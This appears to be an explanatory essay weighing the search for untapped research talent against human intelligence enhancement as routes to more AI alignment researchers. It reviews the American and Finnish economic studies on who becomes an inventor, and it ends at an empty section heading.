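# Untapped research talent and "lost Einsteins" as an alternative to enhancing human intelligence

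## What are "lost Einsteins", and what are they an alternative to?

A "lost Einstein" is a person who would have made important discoveries or inventions but never entered research or invention because they lacked opportunity or exposure. Alex Bell and other economists popularized the phrase with a study of American inventors' childhoods. Such losses leave few traces, so the clearest examples are people whose talent was nearly missed. In *The Talent Equation*, Agarwal and Gaule (2025) describe Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras with no formal college education, who in 1913 sent pages of formulas to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. Hardy was at first unsure what to make of them, but he then brought Ramanujan to Cambridge, where Ramanujan became one of the great mathematicians.

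"Lost Einsteins" are very able people who never reach research because of poverty, because of where they were born, or because they never met a researcher. The term comes from the economics of innovation, but it bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence. Alignment research tries to make advanced AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and to check that they do. Some of the people most worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks the best humans at practically everything, believe that researchers at current levels of ability will not solve alignment in time. They want to create more intelligent humans who could. The alternative is to find and fund the lost Einsteins who already exist. A donor could support both, but in practice the two proposals compete for the same philanthropic money, so it matters which would do more.

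### The case for enhancement

Human enhancement here means raising human intelligence by biological or technical means, in embryos or adults. Its advocates often call it "human intelligence amplification", and add "strong" when they mean producing people at or above genius level.

One route, embryo selection, is already sold commercially. Parents using in vitro fertilisation choose among their embryos based on the embryos' genes, and Live Science (2026) names Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus as companies that offer this. Germline editing alters the genes of embryos or reproductive cells, so the child carries the change and can pass it on. According to KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*, using it to produce a baby is illegal in the United States, although start-ups are working towards it. The Chinese scientist who announced the first such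 birth in 2018 received a prison sentence. Both methods affect only people not yet born. Changing adult brains, through gene editing or a direct connection to a computer, would help people who can already do research, but these methods remain speculative.

The best-known argument for enhancement as a response to AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They make it in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They do not think alignment is unsolvable. In an earlier list of the obstacles on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky wrote that he was not claiming any of them were impossible for ordinary human science to overcome, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. He objected that the first serious failure with a superintelligence would leave no chance to try again.

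That is why Yudkowsky and Soares care so much about whether researchers can tell a real solution from an apparent one. Alchemists could not tell the difference, and nothing stopped them from sincerely believing they were learning to turn lead into gold. Scientists still cling to pet theories until experiments force them to give them up, which is tolerable in chemistry but would be fatal here. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think researchers can hand the job to an AI either, because an AI that could solve a problem too hard for the best humans would already be dangerous, and its makers could not check its answer. They see smarter humans as safer because humans come "pre-aligned", with roughly the same motives and emotions as everyone else. People one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann might catch their own rationalisations so reliably that when they expected an idea to work,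 it would.

This conjecture is about judgement as much as cleverness, and there is little evidence for it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Einstein reached general relativity from slight evidence, by thinking hard. But he also spent his last decades on a unified field theory that led nowhere, so his career does not show that false confidence fades as ability rises. They say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, and describe enhancement as the most promising of several options that deserve money. They also say that AI companies must stop first. Enhanced researchers would need to be numerous and to have years or decades, and could not outpace an industry that was still building AI.

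Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has written most about how enhancement might happen and why it would help. He is a mathematician who, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, spent seven years on the AI problem before co-founding the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that supports the new reproductive technologies. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he argues that humanity is short of ideas and that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones, just as surgery takes more knowledge than cutting someone open. On this argument, extra brainpower should help people trying to make AI safe more than people who would build it carelessly.

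Benson-Tilsen also uses what philosophers call the reversal test. Making people less intelligent would surely not reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so raising it probably reduces the danger. He does not offer this as a proof, and it is unclear from this argument how large the benefit is or whether it arrives in time. Some of his other reasons are social. If millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases, the public would see less need to gamble on superintelligence, and AI developers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people plainly cleverer than themselves.

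The obvious reply is that some of the new geniuses would go and build dangerous AI. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this is a valid concern and collected the reasons for worry in a sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He has also answered, in *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, the objection he meets most often, that AI will outrun children who still have to grow up. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence; "reprogenetics" is his word for technology that lets parents make genetic choices for their future children.)

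Human enhancement has begun to attract funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, planned to give $2–4 million in 2026 in a round devoted to human self-enhancement and empowerment, and Benson-Tilsen was among those recommending grants. In the comments on *New cause area*, an appeal to the effective altruism movement, he said that an extra dollar now does much more good in enhancement, or in campaigning for a ban on AGI research, than in alignment research, though he conceded that this opinion was controversial.

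Much of this case applies equally to finding talent. A girl discovered in a village school is as human as a child selected as an embryo, and her ideas count too if the world is short of them. The worry about careless AI developers remains, since a talent scout cannot control what a gifted student does at thirty. Only two of the claims favour enhancement over finding talent. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the work requires people beyond Einstein's level, and a search can find only people who already exist. Benson-Tilsen believes that putting more resources into alignment "basically doesn't help at the moment", which, if true, counts against recruiting more ordinarily gifted researchers, wherever they come from.

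### From birth to alignment research

In debates about enhancement, finding clever students and paying them to work on the risk has mostly come up as a passing suggestion. The detailed case for searching for talent comes from economists such as Agarwal and Gaule, who write mainly about energy, health and economic growth and mention AI only briefly. They also co-founded the Global Talent Fund, which pays for programmes of the kind they recommend, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

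The claim is easiest to examine as a series of steps, and some people drop out at each one. A child is born with unusual ability and develops it. Somebody notices the ability, and somebody trains the young person, who then enters research and chooses to work on alignment.

Talent can first be lost during development. Agarwal and Gaule define talent as the capacity to solve novel problems efficiently in a person's late teens, and they take it to be a product of both innate ability and accumulated learning. A child can therefore lose it through bad schooling or lead paint, even if nobody misjudges her ability. A commenter on *New cause area* claimed that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity, raises IQ for less than a dollar a point, and doubted that any enhancement technology could match it. Benson-Tilsen welcomed the charity's work but replied that he specifically wanted more people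 at the very top. Raising millions of children's IQs by a few points is a different goal from producing a few hundred extraordinary researchers, and the lost-Einstein proposal is mainly about the second.

Ability that has developed may still go unnoticed. Standardised tests can miss creative reasoning, and pupils in remote places may never sit them. Teachers sometimes mistake a precocious child for a disruptive one. Even when somebody notices the ability, the family may not know that advanced training exists, and Agarwal and Gaule cite psychological studies in which early promise faded for lack of mentors and able peers. Economists give particular weight to exposure to innovation, meaning childhood contact with inventors through family or neighbourhood. A child who has never met an inventor may not think of inventing as a possible career.

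Trained people must still choose research over other careers, which can pay better. Agarwal and Gaule cite earlier economists who argued that countries prosper when their brightest people become researchers, engineers or entrepreneurs, and suffer when those people instead exploit financial and legal systems. The last step is choosing a field, and someone who got their chance through a mathematics scholarship may want to stay in mathematics.

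Because the links come one after another, their losses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 children are born with the necessary ability and that half of those remaining drop out at each of the five later links. About 31 end up in alignment research. A programme that eliminated the losses at one link would double that number to about 62, but more than 900 would still drop out at the other links. So a scheme can be very good at discovering children and still add almost nothing to alignment if the later links are weak enough.

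Enhancement affects only the first link, or the second in adults. An enhanced child still needs schooling and a reason to care about AI. Wealthy parents can be relied on to find a good school, but another commenter on *New cause area* doubted that children of rich, driven parents would grow up to use their gifts for the greater good. The objection that gifted people might do something else with their lives therefore applies to enhancement as well as to the lost-Einstein proposal.

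What would help a person depends on where in the chain they drop out. Suppose Nasrin grows up on a river island in Bangladesh. She works out how to predict the ferry's delays from the height of the water, but her school stops at the fifth year and she never meets anyone who could recognise the achievement. Nasrin is undiscovered talent: an able person whose ability was never developed or noticed. Economists call this the extensive margin, because reaching her adds a new person to the pool. Now suppose Temur wins a silver medal for Uzbekistan at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school pupils in teams of up to six per country. He is well known in Uzbek mathematics, but his father falls ill and he takes a job maintaining a bank's software. Temur is underused talent: a person already known to be exceptional who does not enter research, or produces less there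 than he could. This is the intensive margin, where the gain comes from getting more out of people already identified.

Temur is much easier to study and help because his name is on a list of olympiad contestants. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) used such lists and found that IMO participants from low-income countries went on to produce 34 percent fewer publications than equally talented contestants from rich ones. There is no similar list of people like Nasrin, so evidence about olympiad contestants cannot show how many there are, and a programme that helps medallists will not reach them.

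### What the search would have to deliver

To show that finding lost Einsteins is better than enhancement, defenders of the proposal must first show that such people exist in useful numbers, and gaps in achievement alone can't establish that. Agarwal and Gaule note that developing economies are home to about 90 percent of the world's young people, yet most Nobel prizes in the sciences go to natives of Europe, Japan and the United States. We would expect this gap if talent were being wasted on a huge scale, but it doesn't show how much was lost in early childhood, too early for any scholarship to help, and how much was lost later, among people who could still have done the work.

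The defenders must also show that somebody can find these people at an affordable cost and that helping them makes a difference. A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a scholarship supports 100 gifted students and 30 become researchers, but 25 of those would have become researchers anyway, the programme added only five. Selecting the most impressive applicants widens the gap between a programme's apparent and actual effect, because they are the most likely to succeed without help. Agarwal and Gaule call for systematic tracking of promising young people, and warn that funders may otherwise spend money on programmes that only appear to work.

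The conversion rate is the share of people helped by a programme who end up doing the work it was meant to produce. In the example, the rate is 30 percent if the aim was to produce researchers of any kind. If the aim was to produce alignment researchers and only two of the 30 chose alignment, the rate is 2 percent, and the counterfactual effect on alignment may be smaller still.

The last requirement is that the people found are able enough, and judging this requires a measure of how unusual someone is. Statisticians use the standard deviation (SD), a unit of distance from the average. IQ tests set the average at 100 and usually set one SD at 15 points, so a score of 145 is three SDs above average. On a normal curve, the bell shape that test-makers fit to their scores, about 1 person in 741 is more than three SDs above average and about 1 in 31,600 is more than four. Each additional SD reduces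 the proportion by a larger factor than the one before. Enhancement might in principle produce people abler than anyone alive, which no search can do, but the first children would take about two decades to grow up.

How much this ceiling matters depends on what kind of problem alignment is. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that solving it requires minds a step or two beyond Einstein's, even a thousand people like Temur would fail, though their mistakes would be sophisticated. If many strong researchers can solve it by correcting one another over years, as has happened with most scientific problems, then people with enough ability may already exist, and the difficulty is moving them from jobs like writing software for a bank into alignment research.

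## How many able American children never become inventors?

The best-known evidence of undiscovered talent comes from *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2017) by Bell, Chetty and colleagues, the economists who popularized the phrase "lost Einsteins". Patent records give an inventor's name and city but not their age, sex or parents, so the economists matched the records with federal income tax returns. They counted everyone named as an inventor on a patent granted between 1996 and 2014 or on an application filed between 2001 and 2012, including employees whose company owns the patent. They found tax records for about 88 percent of these people, or 1.2 million inventors.

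The comparison between inventors and everyone else covered 16.4 million citizens born between 1980 and 1984 whose parents had claimed them as dependants on a tax return. By 2014, when they were in their early thirties, 34,973 of them had become inventors, or about 2 in 1,000. A third set of records held the test scores of 2.5 million pupils in New York City's public schools. About 430,000 of those pupils were the right age for the analysis, and only 452 of them became inventors.

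### Who becomes an inventor

Children of the richest 1 percent of parents were ten times as likely to become inventors as children of parents with below-median incomes. In conference slides on the same work, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2018) put the two rates at 8.3 and 0.84 per 1,000. Even among rich families, the rate rose with income, and was 22 percent higher at the 99th percentile of parental income (about $420,000 a year) than at the 95th (about $193,000). Few families at either level would be unable to afford a child's education, so the economists doubt that money alone explains the pattern.

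The gap between the sexes is also large. Men make up 82 percent of 40-year-old inventors. Women's share has risen steadily, from 7 percent of inventors born in 1940 to 18 percent of those born in 1980, but at that pace it would take another 118 years to reach half.

Tax returns do not record race, so the racial comparison comes from New York alone. White pupils there were more than three times as likely to become inventors as Black pupils. The table gives each group's observed number of inventors per 1,000 pupils, then the estimated number if its parents' incomes, or its third-grade maths scores, matched those of white pupils.

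| Pupils | Observed | With white pupils' family incomes | With white pupils' maths scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Black | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Hispanic | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Asian | 3.3 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Family income accounts for about half the gap in invention rates between Black and white pupils, and third-grade scores account for less than a tenth. Parental income can't explain all the differences between groups, because Asian pupils became inventors at twice the rate of white pupils even though their parents earned less on average. These rates are based on only 452 inventors, about 38 of whom were Hispanic.

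### What maths scores explain

To test whether a gap in patenting reflected a gap in ability, Bell and colleagues used maths scores from third grade, when pupils are eight or nine, as a rough measure of inventive potential. Once they knew a pupil's maths score, the English score didn't help them predict who would invent.

"Who Becomes an Inventor in America?" compares New York pupils from the richest fifth of families in the sample with all the others. Of the richer pupils, 1.93 per 1,000 became inventors, against 0.52 per 1,000 of the others. The paper then gives extra weight to pupils in the poorer group with high third-grade test scores, so that both groups have the same spread of scores. This raises the poorer group's rate to 0.96 and reduces the gap from 1.41 to 0.97 per 1,000. Third-grade scores therefore account for 31.2 percent of the original gap.

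That figure is imprecise. *The Lifecycle of Inventors*, a preliminary presentation of the project by Bell, Chetty and colleagues, put it at 30.9 percent with a standard error of 8.5 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 48 percent. Only about 222,000 pupils had a third-grade maths score, and at the rate the economists report, about 185 of them became inventors.

The remaining two-thirds of the gap might include lost Einsteins. Among pupils who scored in the top 5 percent, those from richer families were more than twice as likely to become inventors as the rest. Opportunity Insights, the research institute behind the project, goes further in its summary, *Finding America's "Lost Einsteins"*, stating that poor pupils in the top 5 percent were no more likely to become inventors than affluent pupils with below-average scores. It would be unwise to rely on this claim,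 because the graph that compares rich and poor pupils score by score splits the roughly 185 inventors into 40 groups, an average of fewer than five per group.

However, many high-scoring pupils came from outside the richest fifth of families. The slides show that 23 percent of pupils from the richest fifth scored in the top tenth in maths, compared with 7 percent of the others, but there were four times as many of the others. In every 1,000 pupils, about 46 high scorers came from the richest fifth and about 56 from the rest. An article in Mother Jones magazine called "lost Einsteins" almost certainly the right phrase for girls but less clearly right for poor children and children of colour. The scores give some support to that distinction. Pupils outside the richest fifth were less than a third as likely to reach the top tenth, whereas girls' scores were almost identical to boys' in third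 grade, and differences in scores explained only 2.4 percent of the gap between the sexes in becoming inventors.

By eighth grade, test scores account for 48 percent of the income gap in invention, which the economists interpret as a sign that poorer children start out level with richer ones and fall behind. They extended the trend backwards and calculated that scores at birth would explain only 5.7 percent, but that estimate rests on a straight line through six points, extended across eight years without test data. The economists also acknowledge that the trend may arise because tests get better at detecting lasting differences in ability as children grow older. Their wording became more careful over time. In the abstract of the November 2017 version, Bell and colleagues wrote that differences in "innate ability, as measured by test scores in early childhood" explained relatively little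 of the gaps. In the abstract of the journal version, *Who becomes an inventor in America?* (2019), they wrote only that the gaps "may be" due to environment. Finnish records, which include IQ and parents' education, allow a closer test.

College data suggest that most of the loss happens before college. If so, a scholarship that begins at eighteen will miss most of the people it was meant for. At the ten colleges whose students were most likely to invent, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 7.1 percent of students from the richest 1 percent of families became inventors, compared with 4.0 percent of students from below-median families. That gap is less than twofold, whereas the gap among all children is tenfold. Admissions offices had already selected the poor students who did best at school, so this doesn't show that other poor children would have done as well.

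### The argument that exposure is a cause

Bell and colleagues' central claim is that exposure to innovation makes children more likely to invent. They do not separate the ways it might do so, such as giving children technical know-how, useful introductions or different aspirations.

Of every 1,000 children whose parents were not inventors, 2 became inventors, compared with 18 of every 1,000 children of inventors. Genes could explain this gap as well as exposure to invention could. To separate the two explanations, the economists used the patent office's 445 technology classes, which are narrow enough to distinguish amplifiers from antennas and synthetic resins from natural ones. A child might well inherit a talent for engineering, but is unlikely to inherit a talent that applies to amplifiers and not to antennas.

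Their reasoning can be written as a rule in which a child patents in a given class if *a* + β*e* is greater than zero. Here *a* is the child's aptitude for inventing in that class, *e* is 1 if the father has a patent in it and 0 if he does not, and β is the effect of exposure. Comparing different families can't isolate β, because inventors' children may have a higher *a*. But if a child's aptitude is almost the same for two neighbouring classes, and any small difference is unrelated to which of them the father worked in, a sharp difference in the child's patenting between them must come from exposure.

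The economists ranked patent classes as closer when more inventors had patents in both. Excluding patents that father and child held jointly, nearly 1 in 1,000 inventors' children patented in their father's class, and fewer than 0.2 in 1,000 patented in the next closest one. This implies that having a father who invents in a class makes a child at least five times as likely to invent in it.

Whether a child's father is an inventor can't be changed, so the economists next looked at exposure outside the family, excluding children whose own parents were inventors. Children were 25 percent more likely to become inventors if the patenting rate in their father's industry was higher by one standard deviation across industries. The corresponding figure for patenting in the area where a child grew up was about 28 percent. Both associations were again specific to narrow fields of technology. The link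 between children's patents and those of their father's co-workers or their neighbours was 85 percent weaker for the ten most similar technology classes than for the same class.

The link was almost as strong among people who had left the area where they grew up, even when they were compared only with others now living in the same place. Among adults in Boston, those from Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, and those from Minneapolis, a centre of medical device manufacturing, were especially likely to patent in medical devices. This suggests that the link doesn't arise mainly because children settle near home and take jobs in local industry.

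The inventors' sex also mattered. Girls were more likely to invent if they grew up in areas with more female inventors, while the number of male inventors made little difference to them. The reverse was true for boys. This makes good schools a less convincing explanation, since a good school would presumably help girls whether or not the local inventors were women. The economists calculated that if girls had as much exposure to female inventors as boys have to male ones, women's rate of invention would rise by 164 percent and the gap between the sexes would shrink by 55 percent.

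This calculation depends on an estimate only 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It also assumes that the effect of exposure stays linear up to levels that girls have almost nowhere. The evidence for the pattern is firmer. When the economists compared broad fields of technology within areas, women's patenting in a field predicted girls' patenting in that field much better than men's did, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance.

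### Children who moved

Even if all of this is true, exposure might affect only what people invent. The boy from Minneapolis might have invented something else if he had grown up in Tulsa. To find out whether exposure creates additional inventors, the economists studied families who moved.

Suppose two girls move from New Orleans to Austin, where adults patent far more, one at age nine and the other at nineteen. If growing up in Austin makes people more likely to invent, the first girl should benefit more because she spends ten more years there. This comparison assumes that families who move early don't differ from those who move late in ways that matter for inventing. Families don't have to choose their destinations at random, so the comparison can hold even if ambitious parents prefer Austin.

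The economists applied this to 3.6 million children, born between 1980 and 1988, who moved exactly once between commuting zones (groups of counties resembling metropolitan areas). The later a child moved to a more inventive area, the smaller the benefit. They estimated that growing up in a zone at the 75th percentile for patenting, such as Austin, rather than one at the 25th, such as New Orleans, raises a child's chance of becoming an inventor by 37 percent. If so, about three-quarters of the association between where children grow up and whether they invent is due to the place, and the rest is due to differences between the families who live there.

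The 37 percent increase amounts to only 0.045 percentage points because very few children become inventors. If 10,000 children grew up in Austin instead of New Orleans, four or five more of them would become inventors.

The estimate also depends on two assumptions. The first is that each earlier year of childhood matters as much as each later one, which is needed to estimate the effect of a whole childhood because the youngest children in the data moved at nine. The second is that early and late movers are comparable. Support for this comes mainly from a previous study, by Raj Chetty and Nathaniel Hendren, of movers' adult earnings and other outcomes. Bell and colleagues could not repeat most of that study's checks because inventors were too rare. When they compared siblings who moved at different ages, they got a similar estimate but could not rule out zero. The November 2017 version of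 their paper gave a range of 17 to 50 percent for the same change of area.

The evidence from movers also doesn't reveal what it was about Austin that helped. Average local income made little difference to the result, but an inventive city differs from others in many ways. The case for exposure is strongest when this evidence is combined with the patterns by technology and sex. The evidence from movers suggests that place affects how many people invent, and the patterns suggest that contact with inventors is an important part of the reason.

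### Would there be four times as many inventors?

In the study's most quoted result, Bell and colleagues estimate that the United States would have 4.04 times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from the lower 80 percent of families by income invented as often as white men from the top 20 percent.

They got this number by dividing the invention rate among men from top-fifth families by the rate in the whole population. They had no national data on race, so they used all men from those families, because 86 percent of people in top-fifth households are white. The figure therefore combines the effects of sex and family income, with no separate estimate for race. The published numbers allow a rough split between sex and income. Men born in the early 1980s invented at about 1.6 times the average rate, so raising women to men's rate would produce about 1.6 times as many inventors.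 Raising everyone from there to the rate of men from top-fifth families would multiply the number again by about 2.5, which includes any effect of race.

The number of inventors born between 1980 and 1984 would rise from 34,973 to about 141,000. By this estimate, about 106,000 inventors were missing, or about 21,000 per birth year.

That figure is better read as a ceiling than as an estimate. It treats the whole difference in rates as lost opportunity, although about a third of the income gap is associated with differences in maths that already exist in third grade. It also makes no allowance for people who know what inventors do and would rather do something else. The economists' own estimate of what exposure could achieve for girls is much lower. A 164 percent rise in women's rate would increase the total number of inventors by about 30 percent, or roughly 2,100 people per birth year. They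 could not make the same estimate for race or income. Very few inventors come from poor families, and rich and poor families live in different parts of the same commuting zone, so an average for the whole zone is a poor guide to whom a poor child meets.

The economists also point out that more inventors would not necessarily leave society better off. The missing inventors have other jobs, and the calculation includes the inventions they might have made without subtracting the work they would have given up. A woman who might have patented a heart valve, for example, may now be a surgeon who implants them. A fourfold increase in the number of inventors could also reduce the value of each additional one.

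### From patents to Einsteins

A patent shows that an examiner judged someone's idea to be new, while an application shows only that someone hoped for that judgment. Many important discoveries never lead to a patent. Einstein shared patents for a refrigerator, but he could not have patented relativity. Most alignment research appears in papers and blog posts. Many patents also matter very little. The median inventor in the study had one application and one citation from later patents.

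The economists therefore repeated the comparison by parental income for highly cited inventors, those whose patent citations put them in the top 5 percent of their birth cohort. The gap looked much the same. This is good evidence against the suspicion that rich children merely file more trivial patents. It also supports the lost-Einstein argument, because it suggests that the missing inventors include some of the most gifted children, not only mediocre ones.

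If obstacles stopped only the weaker potential inventors, the girls and poor children who still became inventors should be better than other inventors on average. Bell and colleagues found that inventors from under-represented groups were no more likely than others to have highly cited patents, and that they earned similar amounts or less. They conclude that lack of exposure to innovation stops brilliant as well as ordinary potential inventors, and that many of those missing would have done important work.

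This inference assumes that ability is equally distributed between the groups. That is reasonable for girls, whose maths scores closely match boys'. It is harder to defend for poorer children by adulthood, because they have fallen well behind in maths by eighth grade, whatever the cause. If fewer of them have the ability required, those who become inventors could be as good as other inventors even if few future stars were lost. The economists also mention that discrimination may hold people back after they become inventors as well as before.

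"Highly cited" is also a much broader category than Einstein-level talent. The top 5 percent of inventors in these cohorts includes about 1,750 people. The count stopped when they were in their early thirties, but Bell and colleagues reported in the November 2017 version that inventors most often obtain their highest-impact patents in their mid-forties. A check on people born in 1971 and 1972, followed to about age 40, showed a similar pattern by parental income, but it included only 131 inventors.

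In the New York data, future inventors scored on average 1.0 standard deviation above the mean in third-grade maths and 1.3 above it in eighth grade. On a normal curve, a score 1.0 above the mean is roughly the threshold for the top sixth of pupils, far below the standard of a mathematics olympiad. The study gives good reason to think that the United States loses many competent inventors and some very good ones. But it provides almost no information about people three or four standard deviations above average, because a citywide school test does not distinguish them from pupils who are merely excellent.

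### From neighbourhoods to mentors

Opportunity Insights recommends identifying girls, minority pupils and poor children who excel at maths and science early, and giving them mentors, internships or other contact with inventors. Children below the 90th percentile in third-grade maths rarely became inventors even if their parents were rich, so such contact would probably do little for them. Girls may gain more from meeting female inventors than male ones.

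These findings do not show whether such programmes work, and Bell and colleagues acknowledged in their 2018 slides that their analysis could not identify which would be most effective. Living for ten years in a city full of engineers is very different from spending an hour a week with one. The 2017 version included a mathematical model in which increasing exposure does more for innovation than cutting inventors' taxes, but the model assumes that people without exposure never become inventors, however able. Much of the result follows from that assumption, so it is not independent evidence for mentoring.

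A direct test would assign mentors to some children at random and count the inventors years later. This is hard because inventors are rare. If 2 in 1,000 children would become inventors anyway and mentoring raised that by 37 percent, a trial would need about 68,000 children in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Enrolling only high scorers would reduce the number, but it would probably still be in the tens of thousands. A trial that enrolled third-graders in 2017, when the paper appeared, would not have comparable patent results until about 2040.

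Trials of mentors and role models can produce results sooner if they measure an earlier outcome, such as whether pupils choose a science degree. But most people who take such a degree never invent anything. Even at MIT, only about 12 percent of students had applied for a patent by their early thirties.

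## Is the gap a matter of ability or of opportunity?

The sons of the best-paid Finnish men are about ten times as likely to become inventors as the sons of the worst-paid. The ratio is much the same in the United States, even though Finland has more equal incomes, children's prospects there depend less on their parents' earnings, and education is free up to and including a doctorate. In *The Social Origins of Inventors*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017) tried to find out why, using IQ scores and data on parents' education that the American economists lacked.

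The scores come from the Finnish army. More than three-quarters of the men in each birth year do military service, usually at about twenty, and take an IQ test soon after they arrive. The economists matched the scores with population records and European patents for 352,668 men born between 1961 and 1984, of whom 4,754 had become inventors. They relied on the visuospatial part of the test, in which the conscript chooses the shape that completes a pattern, because researchers think upbringing affects it less than the verbal or numerical parts. The army had no scores for women, so the study leaves them out.

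Overall, 1.3 percent of the men became inventors. Sons of fathers in the top 5 percent by income were 2.5 percentage points more likely to invent than sons of fathers in the poorest fifth. The difference fell to 1.5 points when the economists compared men whose parents had jobs of similar status, to 0.9 when the parents also had similar education, and to 0.7 when the men had similar IQs. Men with IQ scores in the top 5 percent were 3.5 points more likely to invent than men who scored slightly below average.

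Most of the fall in the gap came from accounting for the parents' jobs and education, and adding IQ last reduced it by only another 0.2 points. Adding IQ first would have reduced the gap by more than that, because educated parents tend to have sons with high scores. It is also unclear whether parental education reflects ability or opportunity. A father with a doctorate in chemistry may pass on a talent for abstract reasoning, or he may teach his son about chemistry at home.

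### What "66 percent of explained variation" means

In the study's best-known result, IQ accounts for 66 percent of the variation in inventing that the model explains, parental education for 16 percent, and parental income for under 2 percent. Most of the rest comes from age, region and language. The 66 percent is a share of only the variation the model explains, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of inventors owe their success to their IQ.

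The Finnish model, which uses information about a man's IQ and parents, explains 1.7 percent of the variation in who becomes an inventor. That figure would be zero if the information predicted no better than giving every man the average chance of 1.3 percent, and 100 percent if it identified every inventor with certainty. The economists could assign about 1.2 of the 1.7 percentage points to separate factors, because their method leaves out variation that either IQ or parental education could explain. The 66 percent attributed to IQ is a share of those 1.2 points.

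A low total is normal for such a rare outcome and doesn't mean IQ is unimportant. About 19 percent of the inventors had IQ scores in the top 5 percent, which implies that roughly 5 percent of the men with such scores became inventors, almost four times the average rate. But about 81 percent of inventors had lower scores, and about 95 percent of the men in the top 5 percent never patented anything.

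The shares also depend on which other variables are in the model. When Aghion and colleagues added each man's own education, it accounted for 97 percent of the explained variation, and IQ's share dropped to 2 percent. IQ still mattered, because men with high scores are more likely to take advanced science degrees, but the larger model counts most of that effect as an effect of education.

The method is more informative for comparing occupations. IQ accounted for only 8 percent of the explained variation in who became a doctor, and parental education for 40 percent. For lawyers, the figures were 5 and 53 percent. Invention in Finland seems to depend more on ability, and less on family, than medicine or law does.

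### Brothers, and clever sons of poor fathers

High IQ scores might still be a sign of a good home. To check this, the economists compared brothers born no more than three years apart, using 82,054 men from 41,605 families. Brothers have the same parents and usually grow up with the same family income, so those things can't explain why one invents and the other doesn't. Within families, a top-5-percent score went with an increase of 3.2 points, close to the 3.5 points found when family ties were ignored. This is good evidence that what the test measures matters in its own right. It doesn't show where the ability came from, because brothers inherit different genes and may have had different teachers or illnesses. The result held for brothers born within a year of each other but not for those born in the same year, among whom there were very few inventors.

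Family income also seemed to matter more for men with high scores. According to the model, having a father in the top 5 percent by income rather than the poorest fifth would raise the chance of inventing by 0.6 points for a man who scored a little below average, and by 2.1 points for a man who scored in the top 5 percent. *The social origins and IQ of inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017), a summary for general readers, describes this as a misallocation of talent, in which a lack of parental resources disproportionately harms the most gifted.

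Whether having a poor father harms clever sons disproportionately depends on the measure. A rich father raises a clever man's chance of becoming an inventor by about half, from about 4 percent, and roughly doubles a less clever man's chance, from under 0.7 percent. Percentage points are the right measure for counting lost inventors, and by that measure the clever sons of poor fathers are the biggest loss. The extra benefit of a rich father lost statistical significance once the economists allowed advanced science degrees to matter more for men with high scores, so a rich father may help a clever son mainly by making such a degree more likely, even in a country where the degree is free.

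### Do educated parents cause their children to invent?

Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023), in *Parental Education and Invention*, tried to separate the effect of parents' education from the effect of coming from a clever family. They used records of 1.45 million Finnish men and women born between 1953 and 1981, including 9,844 inventors. As a substitute for assigning degrees to parents at random, they used the distance from each parent's birthplace to the nearest university in the year that parent turned nineteen.

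Finland opened several new universities while these parents were growing up. A woman who turned nineteen just after one opened near her birthplace was more likely to take a master's degree than a similar woman who turned nineteen just before. If the first woman's children are also more likely to invent, her degree is presumably the reason. The economists used distance to a university as an "instrumental variable", first predicting from it whether a child had at least one parent with a master's degree, and then measuring how strongly that prediction was linked to inventing.

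The method assumes that distance affects the children only through their parents' education. That would be false if families near universities were already different, or if a new university improved a town in other ways and the children grew up there. To deal with the first problem, the economists adjusted for the education and earnings of other people born in the same municipality and year as the parent. They also cite evidence that the choice of sites depended a good deal on political chance. These precautions do less to solve the second problem, because they concern where the parent was born, not where the child grew up.

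Having a parent with a master's degree raised a child's chance of inventing by an estimated 3.3 percentage points, about five times the average rate of 0.67 percent. This estimate applies to children whose parents took the degree because a university was nearby. With further statistical assumptions, the economists estimated an average effect of 1.5 percentage points across the whole population.

The 3.3-point estimate is also twice the difference found by simply comparing children whose parents have the degree with children whose parents don't. If clever families both took degrees and produced inventors, we would usually expect the estimate to be smaller than that difference. Aghion and colleagues suggest that it is larger because the new universities admitted very able people whom distance had previously kept out. Living near a university could also have benefited the children directly,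 which would inflate the estimate.

The economists then used army IQ scores for 421,729 sons to check whether inherited ability could explain the result. Controlling for the scores reduced the estimated effect on sons from 4.6 points to 2.9. This supports the conclusion that some of the effect remains after accounting for one measure of ability, which is weaker than the economists' own conclusion that inherited ability is not behind their finding. The estimated effect was also no larger for sons in the top tenth by IQ, so the evidence does not support the idea that educated parents matter most for the cleverest.

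A Finnish school reform offers another test. Until the 1970s, schools separated academic from vocational pupils at eleven, and the reform delayed this to sixteen. The economists estimated that the effect of a parent's master's degree on children's inventing fell from 4.5 points among people born just before the affected years to 3.3 among the first to go through only the new schools. They argue that the reform reduced the number of "lost Einsteins and Marie Curies". But each estimate has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the drop could easily be due to chance. The simple association between parents' degrees and children's inventing rose from 1.5 to 2.2 points.

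### Why the American and Finnish results can both be true

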